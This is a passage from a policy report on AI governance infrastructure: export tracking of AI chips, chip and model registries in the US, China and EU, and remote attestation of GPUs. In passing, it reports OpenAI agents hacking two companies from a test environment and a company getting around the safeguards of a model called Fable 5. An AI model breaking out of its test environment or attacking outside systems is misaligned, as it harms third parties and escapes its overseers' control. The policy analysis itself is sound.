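Doing the assessment first is an improvement, since officials will know more about costs before they choose a method. But the deadline for the requirement has not changed, so the new steps have to fit inside the same year. Officials would have 60 days to turn their report into a draft rule, and then 95 to collect comments and issue the final one. The final rule could come out on the day tracking becomes compulsory, which would give chip exporters no notice. European firms complained that six months' notice of their duties under the AI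 Act was too short.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would do this work, is also short of staff, so it will probably need to rely on methods that already work. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise has discussed the shortage with Bloomberg.

Both versions of the bill limit the requirement to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, which seemed to reward the industry for building nothing. NVIDIA's announcement has largely removed that problem, because a company that has told its foreign customers to use location software can hardly argue a month later that it is infeasible.

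Under the June text, the department chooses the method and may vary it by region and company. For example, the department could accept a certified inventory from a large American cloud firm in Ireland but demand timed signals from a new company in Thailand. That fits the evidence on costs, though foreign firms will see it as discrimination. The text does not direct the department to require physical changes to chips, and it exempts chips inside the United States.

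On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the bill to the annual defence package. People familiar with the talks described the changes to the bill as minimal, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. As of December 5, negotiators had not released the final text. If the changes are minimal, the law will probably begin with an assessment, as the June text does. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done in each of the past 50 years.

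### Objections to tracking

The chip industry complained that tracking might be infeasible, and Hoefer (2025) made a fuller case against the bill in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. He argued that real-time tracking would not work at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque facilities, and learning anything useful from their locations would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. He also warned that tracking would give hackers a new target, that smugglers could disable location signals or route them through other networks, and that the burden would fall mainly on honest companies.

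Rerouting fools ordinary internet location, which guesses where a machine is from its network address. Signed and timed answers are much harder to fake. A smuggler can put a relay next to the landmark, but the relay doesn't have the chip's key, so the question still has to travel to the chip in Shenzhen and back. The point about disabling signals is stronger, which is why an inspector needs to visit a chip that doesn't answer.

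The burden falls first on honest firms, since smugglers don't enrol. The Foundation for American Innovation replies that imperfect software checks would still deter large-scale smuggling. This seems plausible, because someone who resells eight chips can blame a fault when the chips don't report, but a company that bought 8,000 and can account for none will find it hard to buy more.

On security, the two sides do not always answer each other's arguments. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches (which would let somebody disable a chip remotely) and that location data would stay with companies. Both claims go further than the June text. The text only rules out reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, and does not ban one. It also allows the Commerce Department to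 keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would attract hackers no matter who built it.

China's government also worries about these features. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* recounts that the Chinese regulator summoned NVIDIA to answer questions about back doors. A Chinese refusal to buy tracked chips would matter less now than it once would have, because NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China. The reaction of countries that buy from both American and Chinese suppliers matters more. Indonesia or the United Arab Emirates, for example, may accept a tool that only reports a chip's location but object to one that could switch off their data centres.

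For that reason, supporters of tracking should worry about Foster's next bill. Infobae reports that he plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. The current bill would only make smuggled chips traceable, whereas a licence check could make them unusable. But a chip that stops working without American permission is very close to what China accused NVIDIA of building. If foreign buyers come to see location tracking as a first step towards remote control, they have a reason to refuse it.

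### Remote access

Hoefer also observed that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who uses it. A timed signal would confirm that a GPU is in Singapore, but not whether it serves an American company's customers in the region or is part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that China gets two-fifths of its computing power for AI by renting it abroad. The Commerce Department's new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, aims to close this gap in export controls. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a data centre anywhere abroad now needs a licence to receive advanced chips if it provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million on an official scale where an H100 scores nearly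 16,000, or about 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that the four Southeast Asian countries had been among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies.

The licences matter for tracking because they give cloud firms a reason to keep good records. If the department decides to count such evidence, a firm in Johor that can show where its chips are and who rents them should find it easier to get a licence. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes to make this incentive explicit by placing extra controls only on chips that lack certified security features. The June text similarly calls for officials to recommend looser export limits for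 countries where chips have tracking.

But none of the location methods can show compliance with the limit on remote computing. That takes customer records, and even those could miss a Chinese firm that rents through a subsidiary or a friendly intermediary. ChinaTalk also points out that the rule doesn't cover computing inside the United States, so Chinese demand for rented computing could move from Johor to northern Virginia. The Chip Security Act doesn't cover it either.

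### What a year's delay costs

Both the bill and NVIDIA's requirement bring new chips under tracking more easily than old ones. The June text applies when somebody exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The tracking requirement does not cover a chip that has been in a Malaysian data centre since 2024 until somebody re-exports or transfers it.

How much that matters depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year for some time and continue to do so, and nobody retires any chips. The total stock then grows at the same rate, so a year after the start date, chips sold before it make up 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 per cent, of the total. After n years at a growth factor of g, their share is 1 ÷ gⁿ.

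| Yearly growth | Old chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2.5-fold** | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| **Twofold** | 50% | 25% | 13% |
| **1.5-fold** | 67% | 44% | 30% |

If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the 100 untracked units will make up only 6 per cent of it after three years, but all of them will still be there. Delaying the start of tracking by six months would increase the untracked amount by 58 per cent, and delaying it by a year would increase it to 250 units. Three years from the original start date, those 250 units would be 16 per cent of the stock.

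With slower growth, each year of delay adds less, but the old chips stay important for much longer. The customs officer described earlier needed about 98 per cent of lawful chips to be on the list before a missing entry was much reason for suspicion. If every new chip were enrolled and no old ones were, the list would reach that level in a little over four years at 2.5-fold growth a year, and in nearly ten at 1.5-fold. Both estimates are somewhat optimistic because they are based on computing power, and older chips, being weaker, make up a larger share of the boxes an officer sees than of total computing power.

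A government that wants to know who could train the world's most powerful model can mostly ignore an old stock of chips that has shrunk to 6 per cent of the total. But if it fears a particular ability, such as help with designing a biological weapon, it needs to watch the absolute amount of computing power rather than the share, because the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability keeps falling.

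The compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year, by an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The hypothetical training run at the start of this report needed about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggled chips is 290,000 H100-equivalents, enough for ten such runs at once if their owners could pool them. Three years later, a model of the same ability would need only about 1,100 H100s, and the same smuggled chips could train about 270 such models at once. The untracked chips therefore become more dangerous in this sense, even as they become a trivial share of the total.

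Some factors limit the risk from old chips: the chips break, electricity makes them expensive to run, and defences against a given ability may improve by the time many people have access to it. But if owners retired a tenth of the remaining old chips each year, 73 per cent would still be in use after three years, which would do little to offset a 27-fold fall in the computing required for that ability.

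Software can add location tracking to some chips that have already been sold. NVIDIA has looked into extending its location feature to Hopper chips and even older Ampere chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated timed signals on the H100, a Hopper chip. So the hardware is less of an obstacle than the owners, who have already paid for their chips and need a reason to install the software.

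### Building a chip registry in phases

Since most of the old stock can't be tracked at once, a registry of chips should start with whatever information is easiest to collect. IAPS recommends combining timed signals with a central registry, because a signal shows where a chip is but not whether it should be there. The June text would let the Commerce Department build this registry by allowing it to verify the ownership and location of chips already exported as well as new exports. The registry could therefore include chips that the tracking requirement doesn't cover.

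**The first step is to record sales.** Chipmakers and server companies already know what they shipped and to whom. The department could require the serial number, buyer and destination of every chip exported from the day the law takes effect, without waiting for a decision about tracking technology. When the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's sales make up 60 per cent of it, so this step alone prevents most of the damage from a slow start.

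In the second phase, large owners would declare the chips they already have, and sellers' old invoices would show who had left any out. An amnesty for paperwork errors would help, since many chips have probably changed hands legally without anyone recording it. To reach reluctant owners, NVIDIA could ask for a registry entry before honouring a warranty or selling them the next generation. This wouldn't sway smugglers, who have no warranty to lose, but it would give honest owners a reason to register. As more of them do, a chip missing from the registry becomes more likely to have been smuggled.

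Timed signals would begin only after the list exists, because otherwise they would produce thousands of answers with nothing to compare them to. They would start at new sites with chips that can sign their answers, and extend to old sites later. Inspectors would visit every site where the signals don't match the list, and a few random sites where they do.

The early phases rely on declarations, which a dishonest buyer can fake. The paperwork in the Super Micro case, for example, was allegedly false. Starting with declarations still seems better than waiting, because even a false one gives investigators a name, a date and a serial number to check later.

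### Measuring real coverage

NVIDIA's count of enrolled GPUs is a poor measure of whether tracking works. An enrolled chip may have been offline for months, or its owner may not share its location. A regulator would learn more by starting with all the chips sold and counting how many are enrolled, online and sharing their location.

For example, chipmakers might have exported computing power equal to one million H100s. Measured in H100 equivalents, 800,000 are on the registry, 600,000 responded to a timed signal in the past month, and 500,000 responded fast enough to show they were not in a forbidden country. Coverage is then 50 per cent, although the registry's operator could truthfully announce 80 per cent. The export total has to come from shipping records or chip factories, because a total taken from the registry would omit unregistered chips and always make registration look complete.

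The regulator should publish this figure separately for each region and for old and new chips, because an average could hide differences in coverage. For example, complete coverage of Ireland would do nothing about smuggling through Malaysia.

Officials need to test separately whether the system catches smugglers. They could secretly move some enrolled chips abroad or unplug them, with a few owners' consent, and time the alarm. Customs seizures offer a rougher test. If officers acting on other information seize 200 smuggled chips and the tracking system had already flagged 50, it was catching about a quarter. The true rate is probably lower, because clumsy smugglers are easier to catch by any method.

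Someone other than the chipmaker should run these tests. Huang defended NVIDIA's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA had studied Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. The count may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check it, and NVIDIA earns money from every chip it sells.

The regulator also has to follow up on alarms. The June text would let the Commerce Department require companies to report each time tracking fails to confirm that a chip is in a permitted place, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs. The share of those reports that lead to someone finding the chip is perhaps the most useful number. If it is low, enrolling another 100,000 GPUs will mostly add reports of chips that nobody finds.

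## Getting AI models registered

Unlike an AI chip, an AI model has no serial number. Its developer can retrain it, shrink it or sell it under another name, and after each change a regulator has to decide whether it is still the model that was registered. The way a registry handles this and a few other practical matters strongly affects whether developers are willing to register.

### What counts as one model

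GPT-3 was a family of eight models of very different sizes when OpenAI published it in 2020. The family later grew to at least 50 models, and the public had access to only some of them. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this example in a detailed design for national registries. A separate entry for every version would overwhelm developers and officials, but a single entry would soon describe a model that hardly anyone uses.

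One proposal is to register families of models. A developer would file a full registration for the most capable version and then report only the names of later ones, unless a new version exceeded the best so far by, say, 20 per cent in size, training compute, training data or a dangerous ability. After two years the developer would have to start a new family. Every model in a family would carry the duties of its most capable member, which would discourage developers from putting all their models into one family.

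The 20 per cent rule has a loophole. A developer that raises training compute by 19 per cent with each release doesn't have to file in full again until the two years are up, even though the fourth new release uses twice the compute of the model on file. Comparing each version with the last full filing, rather than with the previous release, would fix this.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to large developers rather than to particular models. A registry built this way could have one entry per company, and no company could escape it by renaming a product. But it would be less useful to a hospital that wants to check a model before buying it.

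### What triggers a filing

McKernon and colleagues suggest that a model should qualify for registration if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), or if it uses at least 10¹² weights at a time. The compute threshold would drop to 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on risky subjects such as biological weapons or hacking. Using several measures makes it harder for developers to avoid registration by, for example, training a smaller model on more data.

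These numbers were chosen to exclude every model released before 2024. Developers accept such a rule more easily because they have no old records to reconstruct, but the registry may open with no entries.

The timing matters to developers at least as much as the threshold. If developers must file before training, officials have months to prepare, but developers reveal their plans and can't yet report test results. McKernon and colleagues settle for filing before public release, when the information is more accurate and competitors are about to hear of the model anyway. They accept that a model can do harm before then, for instance if somebody steals it. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked two companies from a test environment.

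A release trigger also leaves out a company that keeps its strongest model for its own use.

### What the form asks for and who may read it

McKernon and colleagues would mostly ask developers for information they already have: who built the model, its size, its training compute, where its training data came from, how the developer protects it, the results of any tests, and whether the public can download the weights. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

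Some items on this list are easier to supply than others. Training compute is a single number that a developer can calculate from its logs. Describing where the training data came from may mean tracing thousands of sources, and an honest answer could help someone suing over copyright. More developers will probably complete the form if its first version asks only for the easy items, and officials can add the hard ones once they know how they would use the answers.

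Only approved officials could read most of an entry. The public could check only whether a model is registered. McKernon and colleagues worry that saboteurs could use the locations of data centres, and that test results could show criminals what a model can do for them. They also point out that a confidential registry is quicker to set up because developers will resist it less.

Keeping filings confidential makes filing safer, but it removes one reason to file, which is to learn whether rivals are running safety tests. A public page that lists only which models are registered doesn't show this. A registry could also publish the kinds of tests each developer ran, without the results.

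Developers also have to guess how a later government will use their filings. McKernon and colleagues say their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, restricted access to powerful models and compulsory off switches among the policies it could support. A developer that dislikes those policies has a reason to resist the registry, even if the form is short. A law that limits the use of filings to a few named purposes would help, though a later law could remove the limit.

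### What a filing number allows

The idea of a national registry goes back at least to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), which proposed making it illegal to deploy an unregistered large model or use its services. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, would require customers to check that a model is registered and would fine developers a share of their turnover for failing to file. Customers would get six to 12 months to learn the rule.

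Medical journals got clinical trials registered by refusing to publish unregistered ones, and a ban on using unregistered AI models would put similar pressure on developers. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that the ban would work best on businesses. No government is going to prosecute everyone who asks an unregistered chatbot a question, but far fewer companies make phones, search engines and other software, and they would demand proof of registration from developers to protect themselves.

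But once a developer cannot sell a model without a number, officials can control the market by withholding numbers, and the registry becomes a licensing system. Neither proposal calls for licensing at the start. McKernon and colleagues argue that safety tests are still too immature to be used to decide who may sell a model. As a safeguard, the website could issue a number automatically once the form is complete. Officials who wanted to withdraw it would then have to give reasons and face an appeal.

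### How China's filing became a licence

China's registry began with a notice that companies filed after launch. Under rules that took effect in March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people had ten working days from launch to file. They gave their name, the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the first 30 filings that August, including some from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

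The measures for generative AI that took effect in August 2023 repeated the duty in almost the same words, but officials applied it very differently. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that a second, much harder filing had developed alongside the first. Before launch, a company has to give officials test accounts and adjust the model until they are satisfied, which can take several rounds of testing. The interviewees agreed that the tests concentrate on what the model says, which by law must reflect "core socialist values".

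Scholars disagree about whether to call China's filing requirement for chatbots registration or licensing. Licensing seems the better word, since officials can keep a chatbot off the market by not accepting its filing. No company formally fails, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies are stuck or have given up.

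A full filing covers the model's design and computing resources, the origin of its training data, and a safety assessment with test results, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies. No national rule limits how long officials may take. The process usually takes two to five months, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 registry records. Beijing city officials say they have cut their average to two months by guiding companies individually, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (gmt8press, 2026).

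Apple may have waited much longer. Apple Intelligence completed its filing on July 8, 2026, but the filing number contains the digits 20250616, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). If those digits are the date Apple applied, the process took almost 13 months.

Companies that build on somebody else's filed model have an easier route. For example, a taxi company whose customer-service chatbot calls a filed model directly can register with its local office instead of making a full filing. This normally avoids a review of how the developer trained the underlying model (Sabio, 2026, *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*). A company that changes the model's weights generally has to make a full filing, but the public rules don't specify how much fine-tuning triggers this requirement, according to Mondaq's lawyers' guide *企业AI备案了吗？*.

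The easier procedure for apps built on a filed model saves officials from examining the same model again for every app. It also gives model developers a commercial reason to file, because customers who want that procedure have to choose a filed model. A filing becomes more valuable to the developer as the number of apps grows, which is one of the few network effects in model registration.

### What the Chinese numbers measure

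China had 346 filed generative AI services at the end of March 2025 (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025). By the end of that year, it had 748 filed services and 435 registered apps (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By October 31, 2026, it had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps (Global Times, *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*, 2026).

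| Two months to the end of | New full filings | Total | New app registrations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2026** | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| **April 2026** | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| **June 2026** | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| **August 2026** | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| **October 2026** | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

*The totals are the CAC's, as relayed by Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), Mondaq, Sabio and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).*

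In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with unfiled and unregistered services among its first targets. By July officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, though for violations of every kind. The campaign probably explains little of the jump in full filings in May and June. A filing takes two to five months, so most of those must have been under way before the campaign started, unless officials hurried them through. App registrations rose later and faster, so the campaign is a more likely cause of that increase. Companies were also launching more and more AI apps, so some of the rise would have happened anyway.

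Money is another cause. Qian reports that dozens of Chinese cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing, so some companies may file for the reward. The Dutch payments for signed domain names had the same problem, but in China, Qian reports, local governments also cite the number of filings as a sign of innovation.

The totals don't match the number of models either. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice in the algorithm registry, once for consumers and once for business customers. Apple registered Apple Intelligence for tablets and laptops in November, four months after its approval for iPhones, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). A single entry can also cover several versions of a model. Qian found that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, three of the best-known Chinese model families, each have only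 one entry, although their developers released at least ten new versions in total in 2025.

Public release drives companies to file. A service has to display its filing number, so anyone can see when it's missing, and a company with millions of users can't go unnoticed. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* explains that the 2023 measures don't cover research or business uses that companies don't offer to the public, so these stay unregistered. Qian adds that the measures also leave out military work and services abroad.

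These gaps are minor for a government that wants to control what chatbots tell the public, but serious for one that worries about what the most capable models can do, because developers use their newest models internally first. A government worried about capabilities could copy China's lighter route for apps but would need a different trigger for registration.

### Europe's two routes

The EU ties one of its two filing duties to training. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before customers do. A developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, but it must still notify the Commission. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, so rivals and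 journalists can point out any that are missing.

This duty puts little burden on developers, because they already track the compute figure that triggers it and the notice doesn't delay a release. But a developer might underreport its compute, and the Commission would need chip records to check.

The second route is a database of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. McKernon and colleagues describe it as mainly a contact directory, because other parts of the Act contain the safety requirements. Under the original Act, providers had to register a system used in a high-risk area even if they judged it exempt, for example because it only did a narrow preparatory task.

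In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping that requirement to save providers work. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU kept it in a simplified form, arguing that registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

They were right to keep the registration requirement. A provider that judges its own system exempt has to write down its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them, but only if they know the system exists. Without an entry, a provider that wrongly exempted itself would avoid both the safety rules and the risk of being noticed. The shorter form saves providers most of the work of registering without giving them that extra reason to claim an exemption wrongly.

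The duties for high-risk systems will not begin until December 2027, so a small number of entries in the database before then would not mean that providers are unwilling to comply.

### How the United States lost its reports

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to report planned training, who owned the model's weights, how they protected those weights and what safety testers had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting such reports every quarter, including plans for the following six months. McKernon and colleagues thought less frequent updates would reveal nearly as much without keeping developers under constant pressure.

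President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the quarterly rule was final. Few people defended it, perhaps because few had come to rely on the reports. McKernon and colleagues noted in 2024 that no existing model had reached the threshold. A high threshold makes a registry easy to introduce, but the registry is easy to abolish if hardly anyone uses its entries.

When a registry loses its legal basis, the old entries remain but quickly go out of date. According to Ansari, the computing power behind leading models doubles about every six months. At that rate, the leading models of December 2026 use about 13 times as much compute as those of January 2025. An official with only the old reports would know almost nothing about current models. The government also loses the regular contact through which officials learn whom to call and what a normal filing looks like. If it later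 promises developers confidentiality or stable rules, they will have less reason to believe it.

Some of the design survived in state law. California's disclosure law, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new frontier model. Illinois followed with an AI safety law in July, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. These disclosures are public, but nobody maintains a national list that would show which ones are missing.

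The federal government has since turned to testing models before release. It finished a voluntary framework for this in early August 2026, according to a Chinese news digest, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026). *Check Before Launch*, by the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory checks and objects that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. It also considers the government testing centre's $15 million budget too small for reliable assessments.

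The export-control order against Anthropic in June showed how the government acts without a regular system of checks. According to Third Way, another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government then issued the order without any systematic finding that the model was riskier than others. With a registry, those officials could have looked up what testing had already been done and how rival models compared.

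Bills before Congress would give the government a firmer basis for checking models, but none had become law by December 5, 2026. An act of Congress would be harder to undo than an executive order, which a new president can revoke on their first day in office.

### Is a national registry worth having?

Hadfield and colleagues argue that governments know only what developers choose to disclose, and that registration would separate companies that follow the rules from those that deserve a closer look. A missing entry is more informative in a model registry than in the customs registry for chips, because so few companies train large models. If ten companies train all the models above a threshold and nine register, officials know which company to contact.

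The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would burden companies less than licensing would. China's original algorithm filing is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise's sources, while its filing for large models takes months because officials test the model and demand changes. The delay therefore comes mainly from the approval step, which the proposal leaves out. The registry could still eventually burden smaller companies if officials never raised the threshold for registration.

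The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. One office would hold details of every leading developer's models, including their weaknesses, and foreign spies would certainly try to steal them. The registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would not collect the models or their training data, which limits what a thief could take. Officials could reduce the danger further by leaving the most sensitive test results with the developer and inspecting them there. Access would be slower in an emergency, but officials can't make a stolen filing secret again.

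Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest for a registry to handle. Developers can't recall them after release, so filing beforehand is most useful for these models. But a ban on using unregistered models is least effective against them, because someone who has downloaded a copy doesn't need a supplier. Foreign developers may also see no reason to file. The United States has said that Chinese open-weight models don't need to go through its safety tests, according to the same Chinese news digest, so American developers may face checks that some of their competitors avoid.

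China holds whoever offers an open model to the public responsible for it. A company that runs an open model on its own servers as a public service has to make a full filing, even if somebody else trained the model, so officials have someone to contact. But the company may know little about the training data, so other countries that copied the rule would need to accept "unknown" as an answer or let the company refer to the original developer's entry.

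The proposal seems worthwhile for the few largest developers, as long as filing remains separate from approval. It would give officials a current list of who is building what, which the American government had only begun to assemble when it revoked the order. It would not stop a determined evader or a person with a downloaded model.

### Signs that people use a registry

China's register shows two signs of real use. In September 2026, the industry ministry's approval records for several iPhone models began to list the filing numbers of the phones' AI services, etnet reports, which meant a second authority was recording the numbers for its own purpose. The police have also inspected companies on the register. According to Global Times, they found problems with training data at more than 60 per cent of the companies they inspected, and more than 200 AI services that had not met cybersecurity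 requirements.

The police don't seem to have picked companies at random, so the 60 per cent figure may not apply to other companies. But it does show that a successful filing is poor evidence of good practice. The police themselves described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题*. More than two years after the system began, many companies still believed that the developer's filing covered their own apps. If users misunderstand a registry this badly, it needs a clearer form or a better helpline.

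An official can check how complete a registry is by comparing it with a list from another source, but the comparison is useful only if someone then finds out why models are missing. Bit Wise reports that the Chinese news site 36kr counted 305 models in China in May 2024, of which about 45 per cent had been filed. Sixty of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have planned a public release. If none of those had been filed, the share among the others was about 56 per cent.

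Officials could test whether the entries are current by choosing 20 model versions in current use and looking up each one. In China, many of the searches would presumably lead to an entry for the whole model family from years earlier. Officials could also run a drill in which a dangerous fault appears in one version, and time how long it takes to reach the person responsible and to identify every registered app that depends on the model. China's app registrations record which filed model each app uses, so officials there should be able to identify the affected apps. The drill would also show whether officials use the registry or instead search the web and call people they know at the company.

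## Getting attestation accepted

Remote attestation relies on a signature from a chip, which is much harder to fake than what developers write in a model registry form. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips can already produce these signatures, and several companies sell software to check them. But signatures have no effect unless someone rejects machines that can't supply them, and few customers or officials do.

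### One chip, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, set the standard terms for attestation. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the device that has to show its condition the attester. A verifier checks the attester's evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's key, and a reference value provider publishes the measurements that approved software should produce. NVIDIA acts as verifier, endorser and reference value provider for its own chips.

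Suppose a hospital rents a server with Blackwell chips to run an AI model on patients' scans. It encrypts the model and the scans, and releases the decryption key only after each chip has passed a check:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a secret key into the chip and signs a certificate for the chip's identity. Software never has access to the secret key, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.
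2. When the chip starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. It mixes these measurements with its secret to derive a signing key, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains, so altered firmware leads to a different key.
3. The hospital's software sends a random number. The chip returns the number along with its measurements and signs the whole report.
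4. The verifier, in this case NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, follows a chain of five certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA generates with each new version of its driver and firmware. If everything matches, the service issues a signed token.
5. The hospital's key server reads the token and applies the hospital's own policy. It can be stricter than NVIDIA, for instance by refusing an old driver that NVIDIA still accepts.

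The hospital also has to check the main processor, because that processor sets up the encrypted channel to the GPU. Intel (2026) offers a combined check that covers up to eight GPUs in one request.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the result. In the passport method, the cloud firm gets a token from a verifier and shows it to many customers. In the background-check method, the hospital sends the raw evidence to a verifier itself. The passport method takes less work when there are many customers, and a recent token still works if the verifier goes offline for an hour. A suspicious regulator would probably prefer the background check because it lets the regulator choose the verifier.

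### What a valid token proves

A valid token is good evidence that a chip is genuine and running known firmware, and NVIDIA describes the token's purpose the same way. The processor's part of the token also identifies the system software that started on the machine.

Approved software can still have flaws. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists problems that its protection doesn't cover, including faults in the application, attacks that take the service offline, and storage outside the protected environment. Tokens also become out of date. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a customer who rents a machine for six months should ask for new tokens during the rental. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that checks its machines repeatedly for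 as long as they belong to it.

An attestation token does not show what a developer trained a model to do. Software on the machine can identify the exact model file by hashing its weights, but a model that helps with bioweapons has as valid a hash as a harmless one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues for this reason that verified hardware is not enough to govern AI agents, and that regulators also need proof of what an agent can do. Getting that proof requires testing the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to govern AI models in use, reports that three of the four large providers studied offer tools that report test results, but none signs the results cryptographically.

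Tokens also can't show that an operator has declared all its chips. The data centre in the earlier example has 60,000 chips, which would take 7,500 requests of eight chips each. If the operator declared only 50,000, it would send 6,250 requests, and every token could be valid without revealing the other 10,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem that requires inspections, intelligence work or tracking chips from the factory onwards.

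Large training runs are hard to verify even when the operator declares everything. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that this kind of protection suited tasks on a single GPU better than a whole frontier training run. NVIDIA's newer servers protect eight GPUs together, which is enough to run many models. But the hypothetical training run at the start of this report used about 29,000 chips, or some 3,600 groups of eight, and a verifier would also have to check what passed between the groups.

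Researchers have broken trusted hardware by physical attack, so a chip's signature deserves less trust if the chip is in a hostile owner's building. Birkholz and colleagues note that some verifiers accept only devices on premises they control. Ansari rates none of the 20 methods in *Beyond Training* as adequate against a state that runs the machines itself. Attestation is much more convincing when the chips belong to a cloud firm that has a reputation to lose and no reason to attack them.

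### The missing relying party

Most people use AI models through a provider's programming interface and don't choose the machine the model runs on. None of the four providers that Ansari studied (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) let those customers verify that a model was running in a protected environment. Google and Amazon sell such environments for other computing. Ansari concludes that the providers' product decisions are blocking attested AI services, since the technology exists, and thinks providers could comply with an attestation requirement within two to three years.

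The parties that do refuse unverified machines nearly all have a secret to protect:

- **Model owners.** A developer can send an encrypted model to a customer's data centre and use a key server that releases the key only after attestation.
- **Cloud customers.** CoreWeave, an AI cloud firm, announced in autumn 2026 that its customers' systems can demand valid evidence before they release secrets or let a job start.
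- **Partners in joint training.** Several hospitals can train a model together without pooling their records. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing*, a guide to software for this kind of training, explains that a participant can decline to join if another's token fails its policy. Either all participants use the check or none do.
- **Networks of strangers' machines.** The decentralised network described above gives a machine its decryption key only after attestation, since it has little other reason to trust the owner.

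A developer that would never send its weights to an unverified machine loses nothing by refusing one, and attestation increases the number of machines it can use. By contrast, the buyer described earlier lost access to most of the market by insisting on proof, which raised the tipping point.

A regulator has no decryption key to withhold, so it has to withhold something else the operator wants, such as an export licence, a government contract or permission to sell a model.

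### How far privacy can carry adoption

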